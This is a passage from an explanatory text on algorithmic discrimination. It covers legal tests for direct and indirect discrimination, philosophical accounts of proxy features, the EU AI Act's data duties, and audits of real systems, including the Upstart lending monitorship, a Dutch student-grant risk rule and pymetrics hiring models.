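British judges require an exact correspondence, meaning that everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the protected attribute. In *James v Eastleigh*, a swimming pool let people in free once they reached the state pension age, which was 60 for women and 65 for men. This was direct sex discrimination because everyone the rule disadvantaged was a man, even though it affected only men aged 60 to 64.

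The Court of Justice has been more flexible but less predictable. In *WABE* (2021), it held that a workplace ban on all visible signs of religious, political or philosophical belief was not directly discriminatory, since anyone may have a belief. A ban on only large, conspicuous signs could be directly discriminatory, because some religions require head coverings. Under the British test it would not be, because some people wear large political badges. The Court was stricter in *Jyske Finans* (2017), where a car finance company had asked a customer born in Bosnia for extra identification. The Court held that country of birth is not inextricably linked to ethnic origin, because nobody can presume that each country has only one ethnic group.

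Weerts and colleagues find that judges in these cases often ask whether the person would have met the criterion *but for* the protected attribute. A man of 61 would have got into the pool free but for his sex. A Muslim employee could say that her religion is the only reason she covers her head. They conclude that direct discrimination seems to require a deterministic link to the protected attribute, while a probabilistic one is enough for indirect discrimination. By this reasoning, birth in the Philippines is not inextricably linked to race in the Adult data, even though its Bayes factor is 362.

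The North district fails the British test because it disadvantages 140 people outside G. But if G is a religious group and landlords elsewhere turn its members away, a member could truthfully claim that she would not live in North but for her religion, even though her neighbours live there for other reasons. The cases do not clearly establish whether the link between religion and living in North has to hold for her or for everyone the rule affects.

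### Tests of capacity and use

Weerts and colleagues turn this case law into two requirements. The model must contain a criterion that is inextricably linked to a protected attribute (capacity), and it must apply that criterion in a way that leaves someone worse off (use). An auditor could check for both as follows:

1. Search for values, or combinations of values, that occur almost only in one protected group. Include those that reveal only a subgroup, such as men aged 60 to 64.
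2. Look for a causal explanation of the link, because a statistical association alone would not satisfy the but-for question.
3. Change the proxy for each affected person and run the model again.
4. Check whether the person would have received a better score or decision.

In the Adult data, "Husband" passes the first two steps, since the same person would be a "Wife" but for his sex. In the third step, the auditor should change "Husband" to "Wife" rather than "Unmarried", because changing it to "Unmarried" would also test the effect of marriage.

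The second step also removes the chance matches an auditor finds when searching many small groups. One of these groups might consist entirely of members of G and so meet the exact correspondence test in the data, but a court is unlikely to accept that people were in the group because they belonged to G.

Courts treat a criterion as used only if it had a significant influence on the outcome, although it need not be the only or main cause. It must also be a reason for the treatment, not just part of the background. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a woman who works at a women-only gym and is dismissed for stealing from a bag in the changing room. She had access to the room only because she is a woman, but the reason for her dismissal was the theft. If a prohibited criterion was a significant reason for a model's decision, the model's accuracy is generally no defence. In *Test-Achats*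 (2011), the Court of Justice ruled against using gender to set insurance premiums even though gender helps to predict claims.

The third step is easy for a column in a table and much harder for a photograph. A *saliency map* highlights the pixels that most affect a model's output. It might show that a face matters, but not whether the reason is skin colour or something else in the same pixels. To find out, the auditor would need pictures of people who differ only in skin colour. Subtle clues in writing style cause the same problem, although an auditor could easily test whether a hiring model marks down CVs that contain the word "women's".

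Weerts and colleagues acknowledge that the legal basis for their tests is uncertain. No court has explicitly required a deterministic link, and nobody knows how many features judges would accept as a single complex proxy. The tests cover a clear core of cases, so a model that passes may still discriminate directly. EU law also recognises *subjective* discrimination, where a person's conscious or unconscious prejudice affects a decision, and there is no established way to apply this to a model. The researchers therefore recommend using the tests to find warning signs and prepare claims, and caution against treating a pass as proof that a model does not discriminate.

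These limits matter most for ordinary machine learning proxies, such as postcode, shopping habits and browsing history. Such features rarely indicate a protected attribute with near certainty, so most cases will probably remain indirect discrimination, which an organisation can defend by showing that its model is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

### The AI Act's duty to examine data

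Discrimination law mostly operates after someone has complained, but the EU's AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to look for problems beforehand. Under Article 10, they must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose.

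Article 10 does not mention proxies or set a limit for any measure of bias. A provider that took the duty seriously would have to look for both direct and indirect discrimination. It could search for near-certain proxies, which might support a direct claim, and compare outcomes between groups, where differences might support an indirect one. Article 4a allows it to use sensitive data for this under strict conditions.

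Providers originally had until August 2026 to comply. The amending regulation of July 2026 postponed the duty to 2 December 2027 for many high-risk systems, including those used for hiring and credit scoring. Discrimination law already applies to the employers and banks that use these systems, regardless of the delay.

European standards bodies are drafting prEN 18283, a standard on managing bias in AI systems, to give providers more concrete instructions. If the European Commission publishes a reference to the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, providers that follow it will be presumed to meet the requirements it covers. This presumption applies only to the AI Act. A bank could follow the standard in full and still lose a discrimination case, because a court would judge how the model affected the claimant, not how carefully the provider had examined the data.

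## When using a correlated feature is wrong, and how the risk is assessed

Courts disagree about which proxies the law covers partly because they have no shared account of when a correlation matters. Almost every feature correlates with some protected attribute, so a company that refused to use any such feature would have little left to predict with. Gabbrielle Johnson, a philosopher at Claremont McKenna College, calls the question of which correlations matter the *hard proxy problem*, in a 2025 article of that name. Developers also face a practical problem, because a model starts relying on new proxies as the old ones are removed. They can't tell whether they have solved this problem until they know what counts as a proxy.

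Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, sorts existing definitions of a proxy into statistical, historical and intentional ones and tests them on the same cases. In one case, a life insurer is not allowed to use genetic information, but its algorithm uses customers' membership in a Facebook support group for people with a particular genetic disease. In another, a bank's algorithm has no data on race but uses zip codes to predict repayment, and rejects a disproportionate number of Black and Latino borrowers. Many people would call both features proxies, but on Hellman's reading, each definition leaves out at least one.

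### Predicting through the protected attribute

The law professors Prince and Schwarcz give the best-known statistical definition. Under it, a neutral practice that harms a protected group is proxy discrimination if it is useful to the company "at least in part" because of that disparate impact. The support group example fits this definition well. Members file more claims because they are more likely to carry the gene, and membership would probably stop predicting claims in a model that controlled for genetic risk.

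In Prince and Schwarcz's version of the example, the group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, which are strongly linked to some cancers. A surcharge on its members would fall mostly on Black customers. Prince and Schwarcz still would not call membership a proxy for race, because it would predict claims just as well in a model that included race, assuming that income and access to health care explain racial differences in life expectancy. A feature can therefore correlate with two protected attributes but be a proxy for only one of them.

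Hellman takes the definition to mean that a feature is a proxy if it predicts the outcome *only* because of its link to the attribute. Zip code would then not be a proxy, because it also tracks wealth and income and would still predict repayment after the bank controlled for race. Hellman considers this a flaw in the definition, but the objection is weaker if "at least in part" is read literally. In the loan example, about half of the district's apparent effect on default came from its association with group G, so district is a proxy under this looser reading but not under the strict one. The looser reading can include too many features, however, because many lose a little predictive power when race is added to the model. An auditor would need to set a minimum loss, which the definition does not supply.

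### A link created by past discrimination

Hellman had earlier proposed, and then criticised, a historical definition, under which a feature is a proxy if it correlates with the protected attribute because of past discrimination or injustice. Zip code in the United States plausibly qualifies. In the example where G is a religious group, district would qualify if landlords elsewhere had turned G's members away, but not if families had chosen to live near their relatives. The support group does not qualify, because people with a genetic disease would want to meet each other even in a society that had always treated them well.

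Johnson's theory is similar but does not require a correlation. As Hellman describes it, a feature is a proxy if it picks out the people it does because of a chain of causes that began with discrimination against a protected group. Johnson calls the focus on statistical correlation a "red herring". If Johnson is right, no test of proxy capacity can find every proxy. Suppose lenders once avoided North because members of G lived there, and businesses closed as a result. Members of G have since spread evenly across the city, so District now has a Bayes factor of 1. A lender that avoids North because of its weak economy would apparently still be using a proxy for G, even though most of the people it turns away do not belong to G. It is unclear what a discrimination audit should do about this past injustice.

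### Choosing a feature in order to exclude a group

The US Supreme Court took the intentional approach in *Feeney*. Massachusetts gave veterans a lifetime preference for state civil service jobs. The armed forces had kept women out of most positions, and in 1979, the year of the decision, 97.7% of veterans were men. If men were half the population, being a veteran had a Bayes factor of about 42 for being male, more than twice the level Sharma uses to illustrate strong evidence. The Court still refused to treat the preference as sex discrimination, because the legislature had not adopted it to exclude women.

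Under this approach, neither the support group nor the bank's zip codes are proxies, since nobody chose them for their correlation with a protected attribute. For the same reason, almost nothing a model learns by itself counts as a proxy. Johnson argues in *Algorithmic Bias* that bias can emerge from seemingly innocuous ways of processing information.

The intentional approach may, however, cover a case that the other definitions treat more leniently. Suppose a university prefers applicants who would be the first in their family to graduate, because it hopes to admit more Black and Latino students. The university intends to select partly by race but does not mean to harm anyone. Hellman notes that the law is unclear on whether this intention is enough to make the preference a proxy for race.

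### Hellman's argument

Hellman concludes that examples can't settle which definition is correct, because people use the word "proxy" in all three ways. The more useful question is whether we should treat using a feature as if it were using the protected attribute itself. If so, the company needs the same strong justification it would need for using race or sex directly. It might have one, so on this account using a proxy is not always wrong.

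The answer depends on the rule's purpose, as Hellman illustrates with voting. A club member who can't attend a meeting may name someone else to vote in their place. If the club's rules instead let its president choose who casts the absent member's vote, that person would still be a proxy under the rules. But we should not treat the vote as the member's own, however often the proxy and the member agree, because voting is an exercise of the member's autonomy.

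Whether a decision is racial discrimination depends on what it means to treat somebody worse *because of* race. Hellman imagines a manager, Jack, who sincerely rejects race as a reason for hiring but unconsciously rates Jamal, who is Black, below Jane, who is white. Jack does not discriminate by race on the *reasons view*, because he did not take Jamal's race as a reason. He does on the *causes view*, because Jamal's race caused the lower rating. A model has no reasons of its own, so on the reasons view, proxy discrimination by a model almost always requires a person who intended to use the proxy. The causes view is compatible with all three definitions and rules out only features with no causal connection to the attribute.

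We also need to know why the law protects some traits and not others. Hellman accepts the causes view and believes that race and sex need protection because treating people differently on these grounds is especially likely to demean them. Sorting people by the first letter of their surname usually isn't. A feature is then a proxy if the attribute helps to cause it and using it sends a similar message. This gives three different verdicts:

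- **Women's colleges.** A hiring system marks down graduates of Wellesley and Smith. Excluding them says much the same thing as excluding women, so attendance is a proxy for sex.
- **Zip code in lending.** This is a closer case, but zip code is plausibly a proxy for race, because people associate such exclusions with redlining. The history matters only through what it makes the exclusion mean today.
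- **First-generation status.** This is not a proxy for race, even if the university chose it to increase racial diversity, because it is much less likely to demean anyone.

Someone who thinks traits need protection for a different reason would judge differently. Prince and Schwarcz list several goals of anti-discrimination law, including sharing risk across society and not discouraging valuable behaviour. Suppose a law protects genetic information so that people will not be afraid to get tested. A surcharge for joining a support group would undermine that law by making people afraid to seek help, even if nobody found it insulting.

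### Objections and replies

Johnson believes one description of a proxy can be better than the others, and uses cases that feel "morally dubious" to find it. Hellman replies that our sense of what is dubious may already reflect a judgement about when to treat a feature like a protected attribute. If so, Johnson's theory is also about how we should treat features. Hellman admits that somebody might still find a good reason to prefer one description.

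Another objection comes from Lily Hu's view that some features are part of a protected attribute. Hu applies this view to race as well as to sex, the case discussed earlier. Hellman responds with the example of an employer who refuses to hire wheelchair users. The employer needs the same justification whether wheelchair use is a proxy for disability or an aspect of it. This reply works only when a feature passes Hellman's test for a proxy, and Hellman concedes that some features could be part of race on Hu's account and still fail that test.

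Machine learning poses a more serious difficulty for any theory based on social meaning. The proxy that Yeom and colleagues found in their crime model combined 58 features, and nobody would recognise it as an insult. *Learning to Discriminate* (Davies and Douglas, 2020) examines an extreme version, a criminal sentencing tool with a *perfect proxy* for race. The proxy captures everything that race could contribute to the prediction, so adding a race column would not change anyone's risk category.

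Davies and Douglas compare using the sentencing tool to a case involving two imaginary towns. Everyone in Springfield is white and hates the people of Shelbyville, who are all Black, but the towns avoid each other and nobody knows about the racial divide. Then the facts come out, including that racism drove Black residents out of Springfield generations earlier. If the hatred continues, "I want nothing to do with anyone from Shelbyville" plausibly becomes a racially disrespectful thing to say, even for a person who hasn't heard these facts. They argue that using the tool could become disrespectful in the same way once its perfect proxy is widely known. They are less sure about weak proxies, as in a version of the story where Shelbyville is only 55% Black.

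This answers the objection, but it makes the wrong depend on whether the proxy is known. A company could avoid sending a demeaning message by keeping its proxy secret or by never looking for one. Davies and Douglas point out that hidden profiling may also be wrong because citizens of a democracy should be able to scrutinise it. Secrecy doesn't reduce the practical harm either, since a tool with a perfect proxy for race gives each defendant the same risk category that a tool openly using race would, and so leads to the same disparities in sentencing.

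### Assessing the risk of a feature

None of these theories determines what a lender should do with a particular column, but they do indicate what it should find out before approving one. A sensible first question is who is harmed and how badly. A longer prison sentence is a far greater harm than an irrelevant advertisement, and on one influential view that Davies and Douglas discuss, harm matters more when it falls on people who are already badly off. Harm may also compound an earlier injustice. For example, if oppression has pushed members of a group into crime, sentencing them more harshly because of the group's higher reoffending rate makes the oppression more damaging.

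A difference between groups isn't always bad, however. Sentencing tools classify more men than women as high-risk, partly because men reoffend more. A weaker proxy for group membership isn't always less harmful, either. Suppose members of a group tend to be poor, which raises their risk of reoffending, but have strong families, which lowers it. A tool that records only poverty will overstate their risk. Adding data on families would make the tool fairer, even if the data also made group membership easier to infer.

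The lender should then measure capacity (how well a feature reveals race) and use (how much the feature influences the model's output). A feature that reveals race but doesn't influence the output is harmless for now, but the lender should test it again after each retraining.

The risk also depends on whether the feature **predicts the outcome independently of the protected attribute**. The coefficient-shift check is one way to test this. For insurance, *Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination*, by Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu, divides the sensitivity of a price to a feature into a direct part and a part that comes from proxying a protected attribute. The direct part could be acceptable under the statistical definition but might not be under the historical one. In the loan example, living in North raises the default rate by 5 percentage points within each group. If those 5 points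 reflect unemployment that discriminatory lenders caused decades ago, controlling for membership of G does not remove the injustice.

Gamal (2026), in *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, doubts that anyone can separate race from its proxies, because officials have used those proxies to decide people's race. Late nineteenth-century US census takers, for example, classified people of mixed Native American and white ancestry partly by which community they lived in. The arithmetic for separating the two still works for whatever race the records contain, but Gamal's objection is a good reason not to describe the resulting model as free of race.

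The lender also needs to know **what removing district would cost, and who would pay**. Suppose it lends to everybody and adds a risk charge equal to the estimated default rate. It can keep district, keep it but average out membership of G, or remove it.

| Risk charge | North | Elsewhere | Average for G | Average for others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep district | 16.3% | 6.0% | 14.2% | 8.0% |
| Average out membership | 13.0% | 8.0% | 12.0% | 9.0% |
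| Remove district | 9.9% | 9.9% | 9.9% | 9.9% |

Removing district eliminates the gap between the groups, but the 620 people outside North, including 60 members of G, pay 3.9 points more. A competitor that still uses district could offer most of them a cheaper loan. The first lender would then be left mainly with borrowers in North and would have to raise its charge again. A regulator could prevent this by applying the same rule to every lender.

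### Who may decide

Courts used to decide which features were too closely connected to race. Gamal argues that developers now make many of these decisions, often without explaining them. Some developers remove zip codes from a model but keep other features that correlate with race about as strongly.

Courts have given developers little guidance. In *Williams v. Dart*, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, kept more than 80 people in jail although judges had ordered their release, and four in five of them were Black. A federal appeals court accepted neighbourhood and arrest history as plausible proxies for race, but not pending charges, because nobody had explained how they would work as a proxy. Gamal notes, however, that racial disparities in charging are well documented. Another appeals court ruled against a Black woman who had lost a job offer because she would not cut her locs, reasoning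 that a hairstyle is not an immutable trait. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) also uses hairstyle as an example of a feature that US law does not treat as a proxy, however closely it correlates with race.

Judges have also disagreed about how closely a proxy must match the protected attribute. In *Rice v. Cayetano* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Hawaiian voting rule based on ancestry, holding that ancestry was a proxy for race even though the two did not fully overlap. In 2023, Justice Clarence Thomas argued that laws passed to help freed slaves after the Civil War were race-neutral because not all Black people had been slaves.

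Leaving the decision to companies has its own problems. In a 2022 settlement with the Justice Department, Meta agreed to remove advertising categories that were "semantically or conceptually related" to groups protected by housing law. Gamal objects that the agreement mostly regulates what Meta calls its categories, while Meta still controls how its algorithms put people into them. Housing, job and credit advertisers on its platforms must also target an area with a radius of at least 15 miles, but Meta has not explained why it chose that distance.

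A company is well placed to measure a proxy, but it profits from the predictions and should not be the only judge of whether they are worth the harm. At a minimum, it could record its reasons and let people outside the product team challenge them. Prince and Schwarcz suggest going further and banning every factor that the law has not approved. This would make the decision public and bind competitors equally, but it could keep out useful features until they were approved.

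### Postcode, credit score and length of credit history

These three features show how much the choice of theory matters in lending. Hellman discusses only postcode, so the other entries in the last column apply the same reasoning to new cases.

| Feature and attribute | Predicts only through the attribute? | Link due to past discrimination? | Similar message to using the attribute? |
|---|---|---|---|
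| Postcode, race | No | Largely | Plausibly |
| Credit score, race | No | Partly | Probably not |
| Length of credit history, age | No | No | Probably not |

On the intentional view, all three are acceptable unless somebody chose them to help or harm a group.

**Postcode** is the easiest feature to give up. It describes an applicant's neighbours, and much of what it adds to a lending model is information about income and wealth that the lender can get directly from the applicant. If postcode adds nothing once the model includes that information, the lender can drop it and lose little, whichever theory it accepts. An insurer that covers homes against flooding has a stronger reason to use location, because location directly affects the risk. That insurer could replace postcode with a flood map, which would retain the information about flooding with much less information about the residents.

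The theories disagree most about **credit scores**. The strict statistical definition gives a lender no reason to remove them. But if past discrimination left Black families with less wealth, they are more likely to miss a payment when something goes wrong, and the score carries that disadvantage into the next lending decision. On the historical view, the lender therefore needs a much stronger justification for using scores. Removing them would be expensive and would also hurt Black borrowers with good records, who would lose their best evidence that they repay. A lender that takes the history seriously might do better to keep the score but look for an equally accurate model with a smaller racial gap.

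The case for using credit scores is less direct in car insurance, where they predict claims rather than repayment. Prince and Schwarcz cite research finding that one insurer's credit-based scores did not act as a proxy for income, but such scores could still act as a proxy for race.

**Length of credit history** puts young people at a disadvantage, though usually a temporary one. The cap suggested earlier would hide who is oldest, but it would not help recent immigrants, who may have repaid loans for decades in another country but have no local history. The feature is not clearly a proxy for national origin under any of the theories, unless someone chose it for that reason. The harm to these immigrants is still clear, and the lender could reduce it by accepting foreign credit records.

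## How audits of real systems are carried out, and what they found

A lender that keeps postcode or credit scores in its model should let someone outside the product team check that decision. An audit usually follows these steps:

1. Decide which system, decisions, period and protected groups to cover.
2. Agree on what the auditor may see and publish.
3. Find a source of group membership, such as application forms, estimates from names and addresses, or national statistics.
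4. Choose the tests.
5. Fix a threshold for each test before seeing any results.
6. Run the tests and report the findings, including inconclusive ones.
7. Agree on a remedy, and test again once the company has applied it.

The fifth step keeps either side from choosing the audit's result. An adverse impact ratio of 0.85 passes a threshold of 0.80 but fails one of 0.90, so anyone who sets the threshold after seeing the ratio can decide whether the system passes.

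Access determines which questions the auditor can answer:

| Access | What the auditor can test | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Proxy capacity, missing groups, signs of label bias | Whether the model uses a proxy |
| The model | The influence of each feature, and whether a fairer model would work as well | How staff treat the model's advice |
| Outputs and group membership | The gap between groups | Usually, what causes the gap |

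Outsiders can sometimes test a system without the company's help. Campaigners placed job advertisements on Facebook without targeting either sex, then checked the audience figures that the platform gives advertisers. Facebook had shown advertisements for some jobs mostly to men and for others mostly to women. In 2025 the Dutch and French equality bodies both found that this was sex discrimination. However, tests of this kind can't show which facts about users the system relied on.

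### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart, a US online lending platform, uses machine learning to approve and price personal loans for banks and investors, with inputs that include applicants' education. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, a campaign group, reported that applicants from historically Black and Hispanic-serving colleges paid more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed this, but agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The agreement, published by the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), let the monitor choose its own tests after consulting both sides.

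Before the testing began, Upstart changed its model to group colleges by graduates' incomes instead of average entrance exam scores. It also adjusted the incomes so that colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one minority group ranked equally, on average, with other colleges. The monitor tested only the revised model, so its results can't show whether the original complaint was correct. The tests also left out marketing, loan servicing and any applicant whom none of Upstart's partner banks would have considered.

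Upstart knew applicants' dates of birth but not their race or sex, so the monitor used estimates of sex based on first names and of race from BISG, with weighting. In the mortgage data discussed earlier, weighting understated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, so the monitor may have understated the same gaps at Upstart.

The monitor would look for a fairer model if a gap was statistically significant and the adverse impact ratio was below 0.90, a stricter threshold than the four-fifths rule's 0.80. Relman Colfax argued that a stricter threshold makes sense for an automated model because a developer can change the inputs and predict the effects far more easily than an employer can redesign an interview.

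#### Testing for proxies

The monitor looked for proxies by training new models to predict borrowers' sex and age from all of Upstart's inputs. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) gives the results as F1 scores. The score for sex rose from 0.649 with no inputs to 0.748 with all of them, which the monitor did not consider a substantial gain. The score for being 62 or older rose from 0.062 to 0.557.

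Several features therefore revealed age. To test whether they also predicted anything else, the monitor trained Upstart's model separately on borrowers under 62 and on borrowers 62 or over, with and without those features. Removing them made a small but statistically significant difference in at least one age group, so the monitor concluded that they were probably not acting as proxies for age.

This conclusion is stronger than the test supports. The monitor defined a close proxy as a feature that is predictive "solely or largely" because of its correlation with a protected attribute. A small effect within one age group rules out "solely" but not "largely". The younger group also covers four decades of adult life, so a feature such as graduation year could improve predictions there just by separating 25-year-olds from 55-year-olds. The monitor recommended limiting this feature further by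 treating all graduation years before a certain point as the same, and Upstart agreed.

Relman Colfax also acknowledged that the tests could miss proxies that the model creates internally by combining inputs.

#### Searching for a fairer model

Black applicants' approval ratio was below 0.90 in each of the three quarters that the monitor examined in 2021 and 2022. The public reports leave out the exact figures. The monitor then trained many alternative models with different combinations of Upstart's features and different training settings. It ruled out any alternative that created a new significant gap for another group or made an existing one significantly worse.

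Two candidates stood out. The table compares them with Upstart's existing model, using Upstart's own measure of prediction error, whose scale is confidential.

| | Increase in error | Loans accepted by applicants | Expected profit for lenders and investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 2 | 4.8 points | +3.7% | −3.6% |
| Model 4 | 15.3 points | +10.5% | −12.2% |

Both improved the ratios for Black and Hispanic applicants, and Model 4 brought every group to at least 0.90. The profit estimates are based on the assumption that the existing model's predictions are correct, although the monitor found that that model overestimated defaults. Nobody could check how rejected applicants would have repaid, because the data covered only people who had received loans.

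The monitor favoured Model 2, arguing that Upstart could not know exactly how well its existing model would perform on new borrowers. When the monitor tested that model on five different portions of the data, the average error had a standard error of 10 points. Upstart had accepted this uncertainty when it adopted the model, so the monitor would accept any fairer model whose average error was no more than 10 points higher. The monitor also compared an earlier pair of models on later loans. The fairer one had been 8.9 points worse on loans from the same period as its training data, but only 0.4 points worse on the later ones.

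Upstart objected that the two models should be compared directly, on the same borrowers. A made-up example shows why this matters:

| Test portion | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model's error | 80 | 90 | 100 | 110 | 120 | 100 |
| Fairer model's error | 85 | 95 | 105 | 115 | 125 | 105 |

The existing model's average has a standard error of about 7 points, so the monitor would treat the fairer model as equally good, even though it is worse every time. Ignoring that the two models' errors rise and fall together hides this consistent difference. Huang and Hooker found the same statistical problem in tests of insurance prices.

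Upstart is right about the statistics, but they don't determine how much accuracy a lender should give up. A difference can be consistent and still too small to matter. But the monitor's range is a poor guide to what matters, because it depends on the amount of testing. With 15 test portions instead of five, the permitted loss would fall from 10 points to about 5, even with no change in the business.

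A lender could set a better threshold by looking at when it rebuilds or replaces its other models. According to Relman Colfax, some lenders reject a fairer model only if it loses more accuracy than they would tolerate in an ordinary model before rebuilding it. Upstart typically wanted an improvement of at least one point before it replaced a model, so it would struggle to argue that a loss of less than one point mattered.

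Upstart updated its model before the monitor had finished, so neither candidate went into use. The final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), records that Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold and a test before every model update. But Upstart planned to use its newest method of reducing gaps mainly when the ratio was below 0.80, because of the cost. Upstart and the monitor never agreed on accuracy. The monitor warned that a lender that insists on equal accuracy will rarely adopt a fairer model, because its developers have already tuned the existing model to score as well as possible on the chosen measure.

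Upstart responded publicly that the approval gap was "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities", as quoted in National Mortgage News' *Upstart says its improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. Those inequities may well drive the gap, but they don't explain why a lender should reject a model that narrows it with little downside. Lenders now face less legal pressure to adopt such a model, because the 2026 credit rule removed the federal effects test for personal loans.

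### Dutch student grants

The Dutch education agency DUO pays larger grants to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023 it used a scoring rule to help decide whom to investigate for falsely claiming to have moved out. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, give the formula:

risk score = education factor × (points for age and distance + adjustment)

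The education factor ranged from 0.8 for university students to 1.2 for the lowest levels of vocational training. Younger students and those living closer to their parents received more points. The adjustment depended on inconsistencies in age records and on how long the student had lived away from home.

Before adjustment for type of education, two students aged 21 who both live three kilometres from their parents each get 65 points. After adjustment, the university student scores 52, a medium risk, and the vocational student scores 78, which is above the high-risk threshold of 60.

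Nobody trained this rule on data, and it contained no information about ethnicity or origin. DUO did not know students' migration backgrounds, but the national statistics office did, and it calculated the percentage of students with a non-European background for each combination of education, age and distance. The office rounded the counts to the nearest ten and withheld results for groups of fewer than ten, so DUO never saw any individual's background.

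Vocational students and those living near their parents were more likely to have a non-European background, so two of the three features raised the scores of students with that background. The third, age, probably lowered their scores, because students over 22 were also more likely to have such a background and the rule gave older students fewer points.

These statistics suited the audit unusually well because they used the same three features as the rule. Students in the same cell therefore mostly had the same score, which matters because weighting by estimated membership gives wrong results when people who look identical to the auditor receive different decisions. The auditor could not use the statistics to tell whether DUO's staff then treated students with the same score differently.

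The audit also could not establish how well the score predicted abuse. In the two years that Holstege and colleagues studied, 298,882 students received grants, but DUO manually reviewed only 3,179 of them. Staff chose whom to investigate partly by risk score, so these students were not a random sample.

In 2024 the education minister apologised for indirect discrimination against students with a non-European background and announced €61 million in compensation. More than 350,000 students had received a score. The table had only four education levels, five age bands and a few distances, so anyone at DUO could read it. But the problem went unnoticed for over a decade, apparently because nobody had compared the table with the population statistics.

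### Looking for badly treated groups without protected attributes

Holstege and colleagues used the same case to test a method that needs no group data at all. It looks for *clusters*, sets of people with similar features, that a system treats unusually badly:

1. Choose a measure of bad treatment, here being labelled high risk.
2. Set aside 20% of the records for testing.
3. Put everyone else in one cluster.
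4. Take the cluster in which the measure varies most and split it into two, so that people with similar features stay together.
5. Repeat until further splits would make the clusters too small.
6. Assign the records set aside to the nearest cluster, and test whether each cluster's treatment differs from everyone else's.

In the 2014 data, the method found three clusters among 214,599 students. The researchers used the national statistics only afterwards, to estimate the last column.

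| Cluster | Share of students | Labelled high risk | Non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: university students, mostly far from home | 26% | 3% | 10% |
| 2: mainly higher professional education | 57% | 19% | 17% |
| 3: more vocational students, closer to home | 16% | 50% | 41% |

The 2019 data gave two clusters. In the first, 17% of students were labelled high risk and an estimated 14% had a non-European background. In the second, 46% were labelled high risk and an estimated 36% had a non-European background.

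The cluster that the rule treated worst therefore had the highest share of students from the disadvantaged group. But the method would have found clusters like these even if migration background had been unrelated to any of the features, because a rule that scores people by education and distance always gives some combinations of the two higher scores than others. Without the last column, an auditor would know only that vocational students living near home faced more checks, and would still have to work out who those students were and whether the checks were justified.

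The method can also raise false alarms when there is no difference to find. The researchers simulated 1,000 people in five clusters who all received the same treatment on average, and found three causes:

- **Testing on the same records.** The algorithm looks for differences, so it will find some by chance. These disappeared when the researchers tested the clusters on new records.
- **Testing several clusters.** With five independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 23%. The Bonferroni correction, which here means testing each cluster at the 1% level, brought the rate down to 5% or less. It also made real differences harder to detect.
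- **Testing a model's predictions.** Even when a simulated outcome was unrelated to every feature, a model trained on it gave the clusters slightly different predictions, and an ordinary test often flagged them. The researchers fixed this by shuffling the outcomes many times, retraining the model and checking how large a difference arises by chance.

Clustering is most useful for deciding where to look when an organisation has no group data. It can't show that a system is free of discrimination, because it would miss a group spread evenly across the clusters.

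### Hiring tools that pass on average

In employment audits, by contrast, the auditor often has group data but combines so many decisions that the gaps between groups disappear. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that has applicants play online games to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and planning ability. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random people in the pymetrics database. It then recommended applicants who played like the employees.

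The researchers could publish without the company's approval. They used only applicants who had stated their race, about 40% of the total. Overall, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest ratio, between the rates for Black and white applicants, was 0.90, above the four-fifths threshold. Earlier research by pymetrics staff had reached a similar result.

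The researchers then tested each position separately, following US guidelines. A position failed if the ratio was below 0.80 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the hundreds of positions tested.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions that failed | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |

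If Black and Asian applicants for these positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most successful group, about 40,800 more of their applications would have gone forward.

A small invented example shows how pooling can hide such a gap. Suppose a vendor screens applicants for two jobs:

| Job | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 480 of 800 (60%) | 480 of 800 (60%) | 1.00 |
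| Finance | 120 of 200 (60%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.50 |
| Both | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 540 of 1,000 (54%) | 0.90 |

Combining results across jobs can hide discrimination. If a finance job rejects far more Black applicants but a large warehouse job treats groups equally, the combined results show a smaller gap. Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, describes a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs (Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*). Dilution was probably the bigger factor in the pymetrics data, because only 0.5% of positions failed for white applicants. Grouping positions by occupation also hid most of the gaps.

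The models had no information about race, so a racial gap in their recommendations means that gameplay differed between groups and that the models used some of the differences. The study can't show whether those differences were related to job performance, because it had no measure of applicants' ability. It also could not test whether a fairer model would have worked. The result is surprising because pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model before using it. The people it used for training and testing may have differed from those who later applied, which could explain the gap.

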